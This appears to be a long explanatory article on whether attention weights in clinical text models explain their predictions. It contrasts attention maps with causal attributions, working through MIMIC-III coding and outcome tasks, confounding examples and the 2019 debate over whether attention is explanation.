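# Attention weights and causal attribution as explanations of clinical text models

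## How do clinical text models use attention, and why were its weights read as explanations?

Clinical text models use what doctors and nurses write about a patient to predict which diagnoses apply, whether the patient will die or return to hospital, or whether a dangerous complication is developing. Most are neural networks, which learn from past records by adjusting very large numbers of internal parameters. Nobody can tell why a model made a prediction by looking directly at those parameters. Since the mid-2010s, many of these networks have included a component called attention, which gives each position in the text an attention weight. This is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the position counts in a weighted average inside the model. The weights are easy to display by shading each word of a note according to its weight. The result, called an attention map, looks much like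 a page that a careful colleague has highlighted.

Experiments from 2019 onward showed that attention maps can mislead, though many published papers treat the shaded words as the model's reasons. Understanding how the maps can mislead requires knowing what the weights do.

### Three tasks and one database

Diagnosis coding is one task for clinical text models. After a hospital stay, coders review the record and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard catalogue of diagnoses and procedures. A model that does this automatically usually works from the discharge summary, which condenses the whole stay. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) show a summary in which the phrase "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm" supports code 442.84, "Aneurysm of other visceral artery". The average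 summary in their training data had 1,485 tokens (roughly, words) and about 16 codes, out of 8,922 that the model could choose from.

Other models predict outcomes. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) gave a model all of a patient's notes from admission until they left intensive care, and had it predict whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. In a second task, the model used the notes up to discharge, excluding the discharge summary, to predict death within a year.

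Flagging deterioration is harder to set up honestly, because clinicians write down their suspicions. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, took patients who already showed a body-wide inflammatory response (abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count) and asked which of them would develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can end in organ failure. The model saw nursing and physician notes written up to 24 hours after the inflammation began. The team deleted every sentence containing "sepsis" or "septic", since otherwise the model could have copied the answer from a doctor who had already worked it out. It reached an AUC of 0.75. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who became septic above a randomly chosen one who did not; guessing gives 0.5.)

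All three groups used MIMIC-III, a database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues released in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). It covers 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions involving critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and it also includes some newborns. It holds vital signs, laboratory results, medications, free-text notes and ICD codes, with identifying details removed. Anyone who completes a course on protecting research participants and signs a data use agreement can apply for access, which largely explains why so much of the evidence on clinical attention comes from this one hospital. The successor, MIMIC-IV, is far larger, with about 364,627 people according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying such records through language models, but it comes from the same hospital. Hospitals record ICD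 codes primarily for billing and administration, so a coding model learns what coders entered, which may not be everything that was wrong with the patient.

### From words to a prediction

Take a note of $T$ tokens. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns them into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each a list of numbers that describes one token in its surroundings. Attention then has to squeeze these thousands of vectors into one. In the version that Jain and colleagues used, it computes a score for each position,

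$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b),$$

where $v$, $W$ and $b$ are parameters that the network learns in training and $\tanh$ squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, the weights produce an average, and an output layer turns the average into a probability:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta^\top \bar h).$$

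Here $\theta$ is another learned vector and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a note has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the note is relevant.

Attention came into use because it improved predictions. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, adding it to a recurrent network (one that processes a text token by token) raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. Logistic regression on word counts did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.82. Without attention, the recurrent networks were clearly worse than this simple model, as one would expect with notes of nearly 4,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the prediction.

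A single set of weights suits a single question. Coding asks thousands of questions about the same text, and a phrase about an artery bears on different codes from a phrase about pneumonia. Mullenbach and colleagues therefore gave each code $\ell$ its own weights:

$$\alpha_{\ell,t} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell^\top h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_\ell^\top h_j)}, \qquad v_\ell = \sum_t \alpha_{\ell,t} h_t, \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell).$$

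Every code has two learned vectors. The vector $u_\ell$ determines where in the document the attention weight goes, and $\beta_\ell$ determines whether the averaged content raises or lowers the code's probability. An attention map for code 442.84 shows the effect of $u_\ell$ but not of $\beta_\ell$.

This design is still in use. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) computes separate attention for each code, and *Structured Information Matters* (2025) does so for both the text of the discharge summary and a graph of the diagnoses, drugs and tests it mentions.

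Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, repeat the weighted average many times. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for every token, its own weights over the tokens it can draw on. One note therefore produces a separate table of weights for every head in every layer, and later layers average vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Feng and colleagues saw no clear way to get a rationale from these weights, so they put a single attention layer of the older kind on top of their transformer, with one weight per sentence, and used that layer for the explanation.

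### How the weights came to stand for reasons

Attention weights were appealing as explanations because doctors are reluctant to act on an opaque score, and the model already computed a weight for each word. The weights add up to 1, so they were easy to read as shares of the credit for that score, and the name "attention" encouraged this reading.

In *RETAIN*, an influential early paper, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes of a patient's past visits, rather than from notes. They presented the design as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability, and said that it mimics how a physician reads a record, from the latest visit backwards. The results supported their claim of accuracy, with an AUC of 0.87 for RETAIN, level with an ordinary recurrent network, against 0.79 for logistic regression.

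RETAIN gives each visit $j$ an attention weight $\alpha_j$. But Choi and colleagues wrote that this weight alone tells the reader which visit was influential and not why, and for individual codes they derived a fuller score. The contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot e_k) \, x_{j,k},$$

where $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code appears in that visit and 0 if not, $e_k$ is the learned vector for the code, $\beta_j$ is a list of multipliers from a second network, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$ is the output layer. Unlike an attention weight, this score can be negative. When the team added two heart drugs to one patient's record, the drugs got negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 0.247 to 0.217. No map of $\alpha_j$ could have shown that. (Choi and colleagues went on to suggest that proper medication can lower a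 patient's risk. Perhaps so, but that is a claim about the patient, and a drop in a model's output does not establish it.)

The score $\omega$ is an attribution, a score for each input meant to show how much it contributed to an output. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many ways to compute attributions and includes attention among them. The most common family uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed, written $\partial S / \partial x_i$ for output $S$ and input $x_i$. If the gradient is 0.02, raising the input by a tenth of a unit raises the output by about 0.002. Because words are discrete, the gradient for text is taken with respect to the numbers in a word's vector.

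RETAIN's score $\omega$ is the gradient of the output before its final squashing, multiplied by the input, with $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ treated as fixed. In the running model, both depend on the codes in the record, so deleting a code would also shift them, and $\omega$ ignores that part of the effect.

For clinical notes, the coding model of Mullenbach and colleagues did the most to link attention with explanation. They had a physician evaluate the explanations, though using only one limits how much the results can support. He looked at 100 codes that the model had predicted. For each code, he read snippets that four different methods had picked from the note, without knowing which method had produced each one. Each snippet was a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. He marked the snippets that adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark some as highly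 informative.

| What picked the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the coding model | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the official description of the code | 48 | 20 |
| Coefficients of a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| A convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention finds meaningful explanations for each code assignment. The second row ought to give one pause.

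### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers keep confusing two properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output.

Word overlap shows how far apart the two can be. The method compares phrases in the note with the official description of the code and returns the closest match. It never touches the coding model. Replace the model with another that arrives at the same code from the patient's drug list, or from some turn of phrase that one department happens to favour, and the overlap method returns exactly the same snippet as before. As an account of the model's computation it is worthless, and the physician found it informative about as often as he did the attention weights.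 (It had some help, since the team left out cases where no phrase matched the description at all, about 12% of the test set.)

The physician's ratings could not establish whether the attention snippets were faithful to the model, because he judged whether the text supports the code, which requires no knowledge of the model. The snippets may still have been faithful, since the weights do at least take part in the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. They also warn against treating attention as interpretable by design without verifying that it is. But they think it unproductive to keep showing that particular methods are not perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so none can be. They find it more useful to ask how faithful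 a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

Recent work still treats attention weights as explanations. In *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025) predicted the survival of 231 patients from Italian clinical reports and called the method interpretable because attention highlights the information that the model "considers the most crucial". To validate this, they asked domain experts in a questionnaire whether they agreed with the importance that attention had assigned, which tests plausibility. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes a family of coding models that flag their supporting text by attention weight. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, calls confusing attention weights with importance scores "common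 in clinical AI literature".

Feng and colleagues knew of the early criticism but kept their attention layer because, they argued, it supplies plausible rationales for use in practice even if it does not fully describe the model's behaviour. That position is defensible as long as clinicians know that the shading shows a plausible rationale that may be incomplete. Shading also does not always help users. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), participants classifying biomedical documents did not find the weights particularly useful as explanations.

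Many current systems are large language models, which can also write out their reasons. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, adapted the language model LLaMA-3 to read a patient's record before surgery, assign one of five grades of physical health, and write a rationale for the grade. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats highlights, free-text rationales like these, and the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer as three different kinds of explanation. A highlight marks words in the note, so one can delete those words and see whether the prediction changes. A written rationale is an output of the model and may mention things that are not in the note, so there may be nothing to delete. Even a well-written rationale can be a justification after the fact. Conclusions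 about attention weights therefore do not settle whether to believe a model's written rationale.

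## What separates a correlational map from a cause-effect attribution?

Treating the shaded words in an attention map as the reasons for a prediction assumes that those words are responsible for it. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace pointed out that claims about what attention reveals rest on this assumption, often without stating it. The assumption is causal because it implies that the prediction would have been different if the words had been different. An attention map doesn't test this, since it shows only one note and one prediction.

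### Seeing and doing

Causal claims rest on the ideas of intervention and counterfactual. An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value while the rest operates as before, to see what changes. A counterfactual is what the output or outcome would have been had one thing been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl placed both above association in a hierarchy of questions, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with medical examples. What a symptom indicates about a disease is a question about association. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question, which is harder to answer because no one can observe the same headache without the aspirin.

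Correlation and causal effect have different notation. $P(y \mid x)$ is how often $y$ occurs among the cases where $x$ happened to occur. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is how often $y$ would occur if someone made $x$ happen in every case, regardless of what normally determines $x$. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the *do* as surgery on a causal diagram that removes the arrow into $X$ and leaves everything else unchanged.

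A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 intensive care patients, 300 of whom have a serious bacterial infection. Doctors give the antibiotic vancomycin to most of the infected patients and to a few others.

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, given vancomycin | 240 | 72 (30%) |
| Infected, not given it | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Not infected, given vancomycin | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Not infected, not given it | 630 | 63 (10%) |

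Of the 310 patients who got the drug, 79 died, so $P(\text{death} \mid \text{vancomycin})$ is about 0.25. Among the other 690 the figure is about 0.13. The drug looks deadly. But suppose the doctors had given it to all 1,000. At the death rates in the table, 90 infected and 70 uninfected patients would have died, which makes $P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{vancomycin}))$ 0.16. Had they given it to nobody, 190 would have died, or 0.19. So vancomycin saves lives in this hospital. It goes together with death because infection leads both to the prescription and to the death, which is what confounding means. (The sum works only because the invented hospital has no other confounder. Real records seldom offer that assurance.)

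More data of the same kind would not help, because a million such patients would still give 0.25 and 0.13 to anyone who ignored the infection. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to research on models, where evidence from one level of Pearl's hierarchy does not support a claim at the next. Its example is a language model that refuses some requests. A researcher may find internal values that predict a refusal, but has to change those values to show that they cause it.

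### What a causal claim has to contain

A causal claim has a direction that a correlation lacks. Vancomycin predicts infection just as infection predicts vancomycin, but infection leads to vancomycin use, not the reverse. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast. The two forecasts always match, so no record of them could show which deserves credit for being right. We credit the model because we know the presenter got the forecast from it. An effect can also be positive or negative, and an attention map does not show which, as with the two heart drugs in the RETAIN example.

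A cause also comes before its effect, but clinical notes may describe events out of order. A discharge summary, for example, may describe the fifth day of a hospital stay before the first. An attention map can highlight both "blood pressure dropped" and "vancomycin started" without showing which happened first. A map over dated visits, like those RETAIN produces, shows the order of the records, but that order comes from the dates, not from the attention weights.

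Finally, a causal claim needs a comparison case. The effect of vancomycin compared with no antibiotic is a different question from its effect compared with another antibiotic, or with the same drug given six hours earlier. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", and Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) applied that standard to attention in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. A map of attention weights comes from a single run of the model on a single note, so it provides no second case for comparison.

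### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose a note reads: "Febrile overnight, blood pressure 84/50, cultures pending. Vancomycin started." A model estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital at 0.80 and gives "Vancomycin started" an attention weight of 0.40, the largest in the note. A doctor who asks why the risk is so high could be asking what the model weighted, what changed the model's output, or what changed the patient's condition.

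The map correctly shows that the phrase received 40% of the total attention weight. The map is more than correlational, because the model uses these weights to compute its output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal work on neural networks, treats a network's whole computation as a causal graph from input to output, with attention heads among its components. But the size of a weight is only correlated with the size of the effect. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is to the model but is not a fail-safe indicator.

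Some arithmetic shows why the sizes can differ. In a simple attention layer of the kind that Jain and colleagues used on clinical notes, the prediction is $\sigma$ of a weighted average of scores, one score $\theta^\top h_t$ for each position. Treat the phrase as one position with a score of 2.73, and let the rest of the note average 0.49. Then

$$0.40 \times 2.73 + 0.60 \times 0.49 \approx 1.39, \qquad \sigma(1.39) \approx 0.80.$$

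Without the phrase only the 0.49 remains, and $\sigma(0.49)$ is 0.62. Now keep the weight at 0.40 but give the phrase a score of 0.49, like the rest of the note. Deleting it changes nothing. Give it a score of −1 and deleting it raises the prediction, from 0.47 to 0.62. The weight is 0.40 every time. (This assumes that the deletion leaves the other words' vectors as they were, which a real encoder does not guarantee.)

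A real network can show the same gap. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number theory problem, where each input has a numbered position. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers overwrote the model's internal values one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect, though it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head they tabulated. Position 11 was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. The attention map correctly showed that prime-numbered positions mattered, but misidentified which ones.

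Finding out what changed a model's output requires an intervention. Deleting "Vancomycin started" from the note and rerunning the model lowers the predicted mortality from 0.80 to 0.62. The phrase is therefore a cause of the output, with an effect of 0.18 relative to a note without it. A model is far easier to study this way than a patient, since one can run it on the same note with and without the phrase and observe the counterfactual directly. Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that the deletion changed the output in this run, but not that it would do so on other inputs. Replacing the phrase with "cefazolin started" instead of deleting it might also give a different result, and ranking many candidate triggers this way raises further problems.

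Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention is by definition not a causal explanation. Woodward's account requires a surgical intervention, one that changes its target while the other relevant variables stay constant, and they argue that attention depends too closely on the layers beneath it for this to be possible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises their point as the impossibility of intervening on attention while keeping all other variables invariant. That claim seems too strong, because software can hold the lower layers' vectors fixed, overwrite the whole set of weights and recompute the output. Nobody can change one weight alone, because the weights must sum to 1, and the altered set may be one that the trained model would never produce. These limits call for care in interpreting the experiment, but they do not make it impossible. Researchers can also delete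 a word from the note, which does not require intervening directly on the attention layer.

The infection changed the patient's condition. The cultures were still pending, so the prescription was the best sign in the note that a doctor suspected an infection, and the model had learned from past records that patients on vancomycin die more often. Deleting two words from the file does nothing for the patient, but withholding the drug could kill them. The phrase raises the model's predicted risk of death even though the drug lowers the patient's actual risk.

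*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) defines a feature's model intervention effect as the difference in output when the feature is present and when it is absent, with all other features held constant. It warns that this effect does not generally indicate real-world causality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and classes most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, as associational unless rarely stated assumptions about the data-generating process hold. This classification is right for claims about the patient but too harsh for claims about the model, since a gradient does give the effect on the output of a very small change in the input.

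Attributions computed from the same data can differ depending on whether they measure a feature's contribution to a prediction or its effect on the outcome itself. *FADO* (2026) presents a method that estimates what would happen to an outcome if someone manipulated a feature in the process that generated the data. It compares this method with SHAP, a popular method that scores a feature by its average contribution to the prediction over all combinations of the other features, and shows that the two can disagree on data simulated from five small causal systems. Attention does not reliably find real-world causes either. For *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024), researchers trained an attention network to predict an outcome from several variables and used its weights to identify the actual cause. This approach performed poorly because the attention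 heads rarely distinguished enough between the inputs.

In a medical paper, "intervention" can mean a treatment or an edit to a network, so more papers should state which they mean. *CRAFT* (2026), on models that read medical images and text, uses do-notation for replacing an attention head's output with its value from a clean run. It states that "intervention" always refers to this replacement and implies no claim about the data-generating process.

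### Must a medical explanation be causal?

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that medicine has to go beyond explainable AI to causability, a term they modelled on usability. Causability would measure the quality of explanations, as usability measures the quality of use. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that a broad range of authors prefer causal explanations where the stakes are high, because these should give the correct reason behind a prediction.

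In one of Hildt's cases, a team trained three networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. To mark the regions that mattered, the team used LIME, a method that fits a simple model to imitate the complex one around a single prediction. The marked regions overlapped only partly from network to network, although the disease was the same. The three maps therefore cannot all be complete accounts of Alzheimer's disease. They might all describe their own networks accurately, or LIME might have misdescribed some of the networks, and Hildt notes that nobody knows which.

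Hildt reports that others reply that medical explanations are not necessarily causal. She describes a tool for diagnosing adult ADHD that shows which questionnaire and interview scores led to its recommendation. The tool does not explain why the person has ADHD, but a clinician can check the scores against accepted diagnostic rules. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the anaesthetists Wang, Song and Wang point out that doctors used general anaesthetics long before they understood how the drugs worked, and that they act on opaque monitor readings when the evidence of benefit is good enough. But they also write that if an anaesthetist takes a high attention weight on one moment of a brain-wave recording as proof that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia, the mathematics does not support that inference. Grimsley and colleagues likewise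 want researchers to look to non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones, and to stop presenting psychologically satisfying stories as causal explanations.

Knowing that something works is also different from knowing why. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* places most diagnostic AI at the level of association, but notes that a randomised trial can establish whether using a system in treatment decisions has an effect. How the system works may still be unexplained, just as citrus fruit cured scurvy before anyone knew why.

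Much of this dispute arises because "why" has several meanings. A coder checking whether a note supports a diagnosis code needs a passage to read, not a causal claim. But anyone who tells a doctor that the model predicted death *because of* a phrase is making a causal claim about the model and should test it, however lenient they are about causal claims in medicine generally. Advice about treatment needs a causal claim about the patient, which an attribution alone cannot provide. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, describe a system that links the services patients receive in hospital to the length of their stay. They caution that such links can show managers where to look for bottlenecks but do not establish that changing a service would shorten anyone's stay.

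## Why can a word receive high attention without driving the prediction?

As the vancomycin example showed, a word's effect depends on its score $\theta^\top h_t$ as well as on its attention weight, and an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose the same kind of model predicts the risk of death from a note of three words, "Patient intubated, febrile":

| Word | Attention weight | Score | Weight × score |
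|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| intubated | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| febrile | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The products add up to a logit of 0.57, which $\sigma$ turns into a predicted risk of 0.64. An attention map would shade "patient" most heavily, although that word supplies only 12% of the logit and "intubated" supplies 70%.

Now change the weights to 0.478, 0 and 0.522. The logit is still 0.57, but "intubated" gets no attention at all.

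If "patient" is deleted and the other two words divide its weight in proportion to their existing weights, those weights become 0.67 and 0.33, the logit rises to 1.67 and the risk rises to 0.84. So "patient" lowers the predicted risk by taking up weight that would otherwise go to more alarming words. Anyone who read the shading as a reason for the high risk would get the direction of the word's effect wrong.

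### What the weight leaves out

The score of each word depends on the size and direction of its vector:

$$\theta^\top h_t = \|\theta\| \, \|h_t\| \cos(\theta, h_t),$$

where $\|h_t\|$ is the vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the vector points the same way as $\theta$, 0 if it lies at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. A large weight therefore adds little if the vector is very short or nearly at right angles to $\theta$.

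Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured vector lengths in the transformer BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Weight times length was generally small for full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages, although earlier work had found large attention weights on these tokens. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but about the same attention weights, so an attention map would not show that BERT discounts common words.

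An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add cannot lower them all. Instead, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains, it can put most of the weight on a token whose vector is close to zero, which makes the head's output negligible. Such a token is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks consistently have much smaller vectors than other tokens. In language models, the first token of the text is often a sink.

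Direction matters at least as much as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token $j$ contributes to the output $o$ of an attention layer:

$$c_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \, \cos(o, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the vector that the weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Without the first token, the figure was 45%. Multiplying the weight by the vector's relative length raised it to 58%, and multiplying by the cosine instead raised it to 83%.

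The cosine also gives the contribution a sign, which an attention weight lacks. The sign is relative to the layer's output, so a token with a positive contribution may still lower the probability of a diagnosis. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) introduced a test of whether the input with the largest explanation weight pushes the output in the direction the explanation implies. Methods that cannot give a negative score, such as raw attention, did worst, and combining attention with gradients largely solved the problem.

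Sinks can still affect the prediction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's vector tends to point away from the others, and that shrinking it towards zero made Llama steadily worse at predicting text. Like "patient" in the example, the first token adds little itself but reduces the influence of other tokens. This effect varies by model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied sinks among the image tokens of models that read both pictures and text. Removing these sinks' contribution barely changed the direction of the layer's output in several model families, but in Gemma-4 the same attention pattern was "load-bearing". A reader therefore has to test a heavily shaded empty token in the model at hand before discounting it.

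### What a position stands for

An attention map shades words, but the weights apply to vectors that the encoder has already mixed with information from the surrounding text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that this mixing is strong in transformers. The vector at "patient" might contain much of what the network has computed about "intubated". If so, even multiplying each weight by its score credits a position rather than a word.

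A model's vectors at punctuation marks can hold information it needs to answer a question. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three language models on small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set some of the vectors inside each model to zero. In the later layers of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the vectors at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only those vectors. Both results held in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma.

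In a second experiment, the team copied the vector at a full stop in one text over the vector at a full stop in another. The source text might begin "Ben is purple." and the target text "Dave is nice." If the model then answered "Is Ben purple?" correctly, the copied vector must have contained information from the sentence before the full stop. In DeepSeek this worked about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, copying the vector had almost no effect. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) instead deleted punctuation and common function words from the input, which consistently lowered accuracy, especially on long texts.

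These results seem to conflict with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found at full stops in BERT. The models differ, though, and a head's output can be small even when the vector it draws on holds information that other parts of the network use. A heavily shaded full stop in a discharge summary might mean nothing or represent the whole sentence before it, and the attention map would look the same in either case.

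*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes "combinatorial shortcuts", in which the pattern of attention weights can itself carry information to later layers. For example, a network could put its weight on commas in the notes of patients it predicts will die, and on full stops in all other notes. The output layer could then determine the prediction from which punctuation mark dominates the weighted average, although neither mark is itself evidence about the patient.

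### Many weights, one output

In the three-word example, infinitely many sets of weights give a logit of 0.57. The weight on "patient" can be anything from 0.478 to 0.753 if the other two change to compensate. Longer texts allow much more variation. A transformer head outputs a vector of $d$ numbers, so when a text has more than $d + 1$ tokens, some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. With 2,000 tokens and a $d$ of 64, a common size, the weights can change in at least 1,935 independent directions without changing the output.

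*On Identifiability in Transformers* drew attention to this problem, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) stresses that it is real for long inputs. One repair removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output, but what remains no longer behaves like shares that sum to 1. The 2024 paper offers a version that restores this property. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) questions how many of the alternative sets of weights should count. Because a network computes its weights from the text, the paper admits an alternative set only if the head's own computation could have produced it.

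### The experiments of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace propose two properties that attention weights should have if they explain predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both properties on tasks that included film reviews, news, questions about a text and hospital discharge summaries. Most of their conclusions concern a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions.

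Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was about 0.44, so the two put a random pair of words in the same order about 72% of the time. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was 0.07 in one class and 0.21 in the other. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, these figures rose to about 0.67 for the reviews and above 0.7 for the sports posts, which fits the account of mixing given above.

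One experiment tested whether different attention weights would change a model's output by keeping the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffling the weights 100 times for each text. In many texts, the median change in the output was small even though one word had held most of the weight. For example, the attention map for a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" highlighted "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

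Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights ranges from 0 if they are identical to 0.69 if they have no overlap. The two sets in the three-word example have a JSD of 0.16. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the prediction, which the search limited to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for classification. Within that limit, the search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. For the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01.

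Jain and Wallace cautioned that gradients are not a gold standard, that the trained network might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. One hospital task, recognising diabetes, was a partial exception to their findings.

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors stand for. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the classifier. In models that attend over sentences, erasing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while erasing a random sentence changed it in 2% to 5%. The most attended sentence clearly mattered more than a random one, but in most texts the predicted class stayed the same without it. Part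 of the reason may be repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal its topic.

They then erased vectors in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. With recurrent encoders, the decision often didn't change until most of the text had been erased. It changed sooner with encoders that mix information only between neighbouring words, and with no encoder at all, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Mixing information between words therefore seems to explain much of the problem in the networks of that period, but not all of it, since attention still did worse than gradients with the local encoders.

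### An explanation, or the explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text do not come from any trained model. They also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not refute it. A 179-word review gives the model 179 numbers to combine into one score, and unsurprisingly, many combinations produce nearly the same score.

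Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they gave every word equal weight and retrained the model. F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01 on the two news and sports tasks, so they excluded both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable for sentences from film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights found for those patients less impressive.

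For the test that most favours attention, they trained a simple model that looks at each word on its own and forced it to use weights from elsewhere. These were its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the attention model | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.592 | 0.700 |

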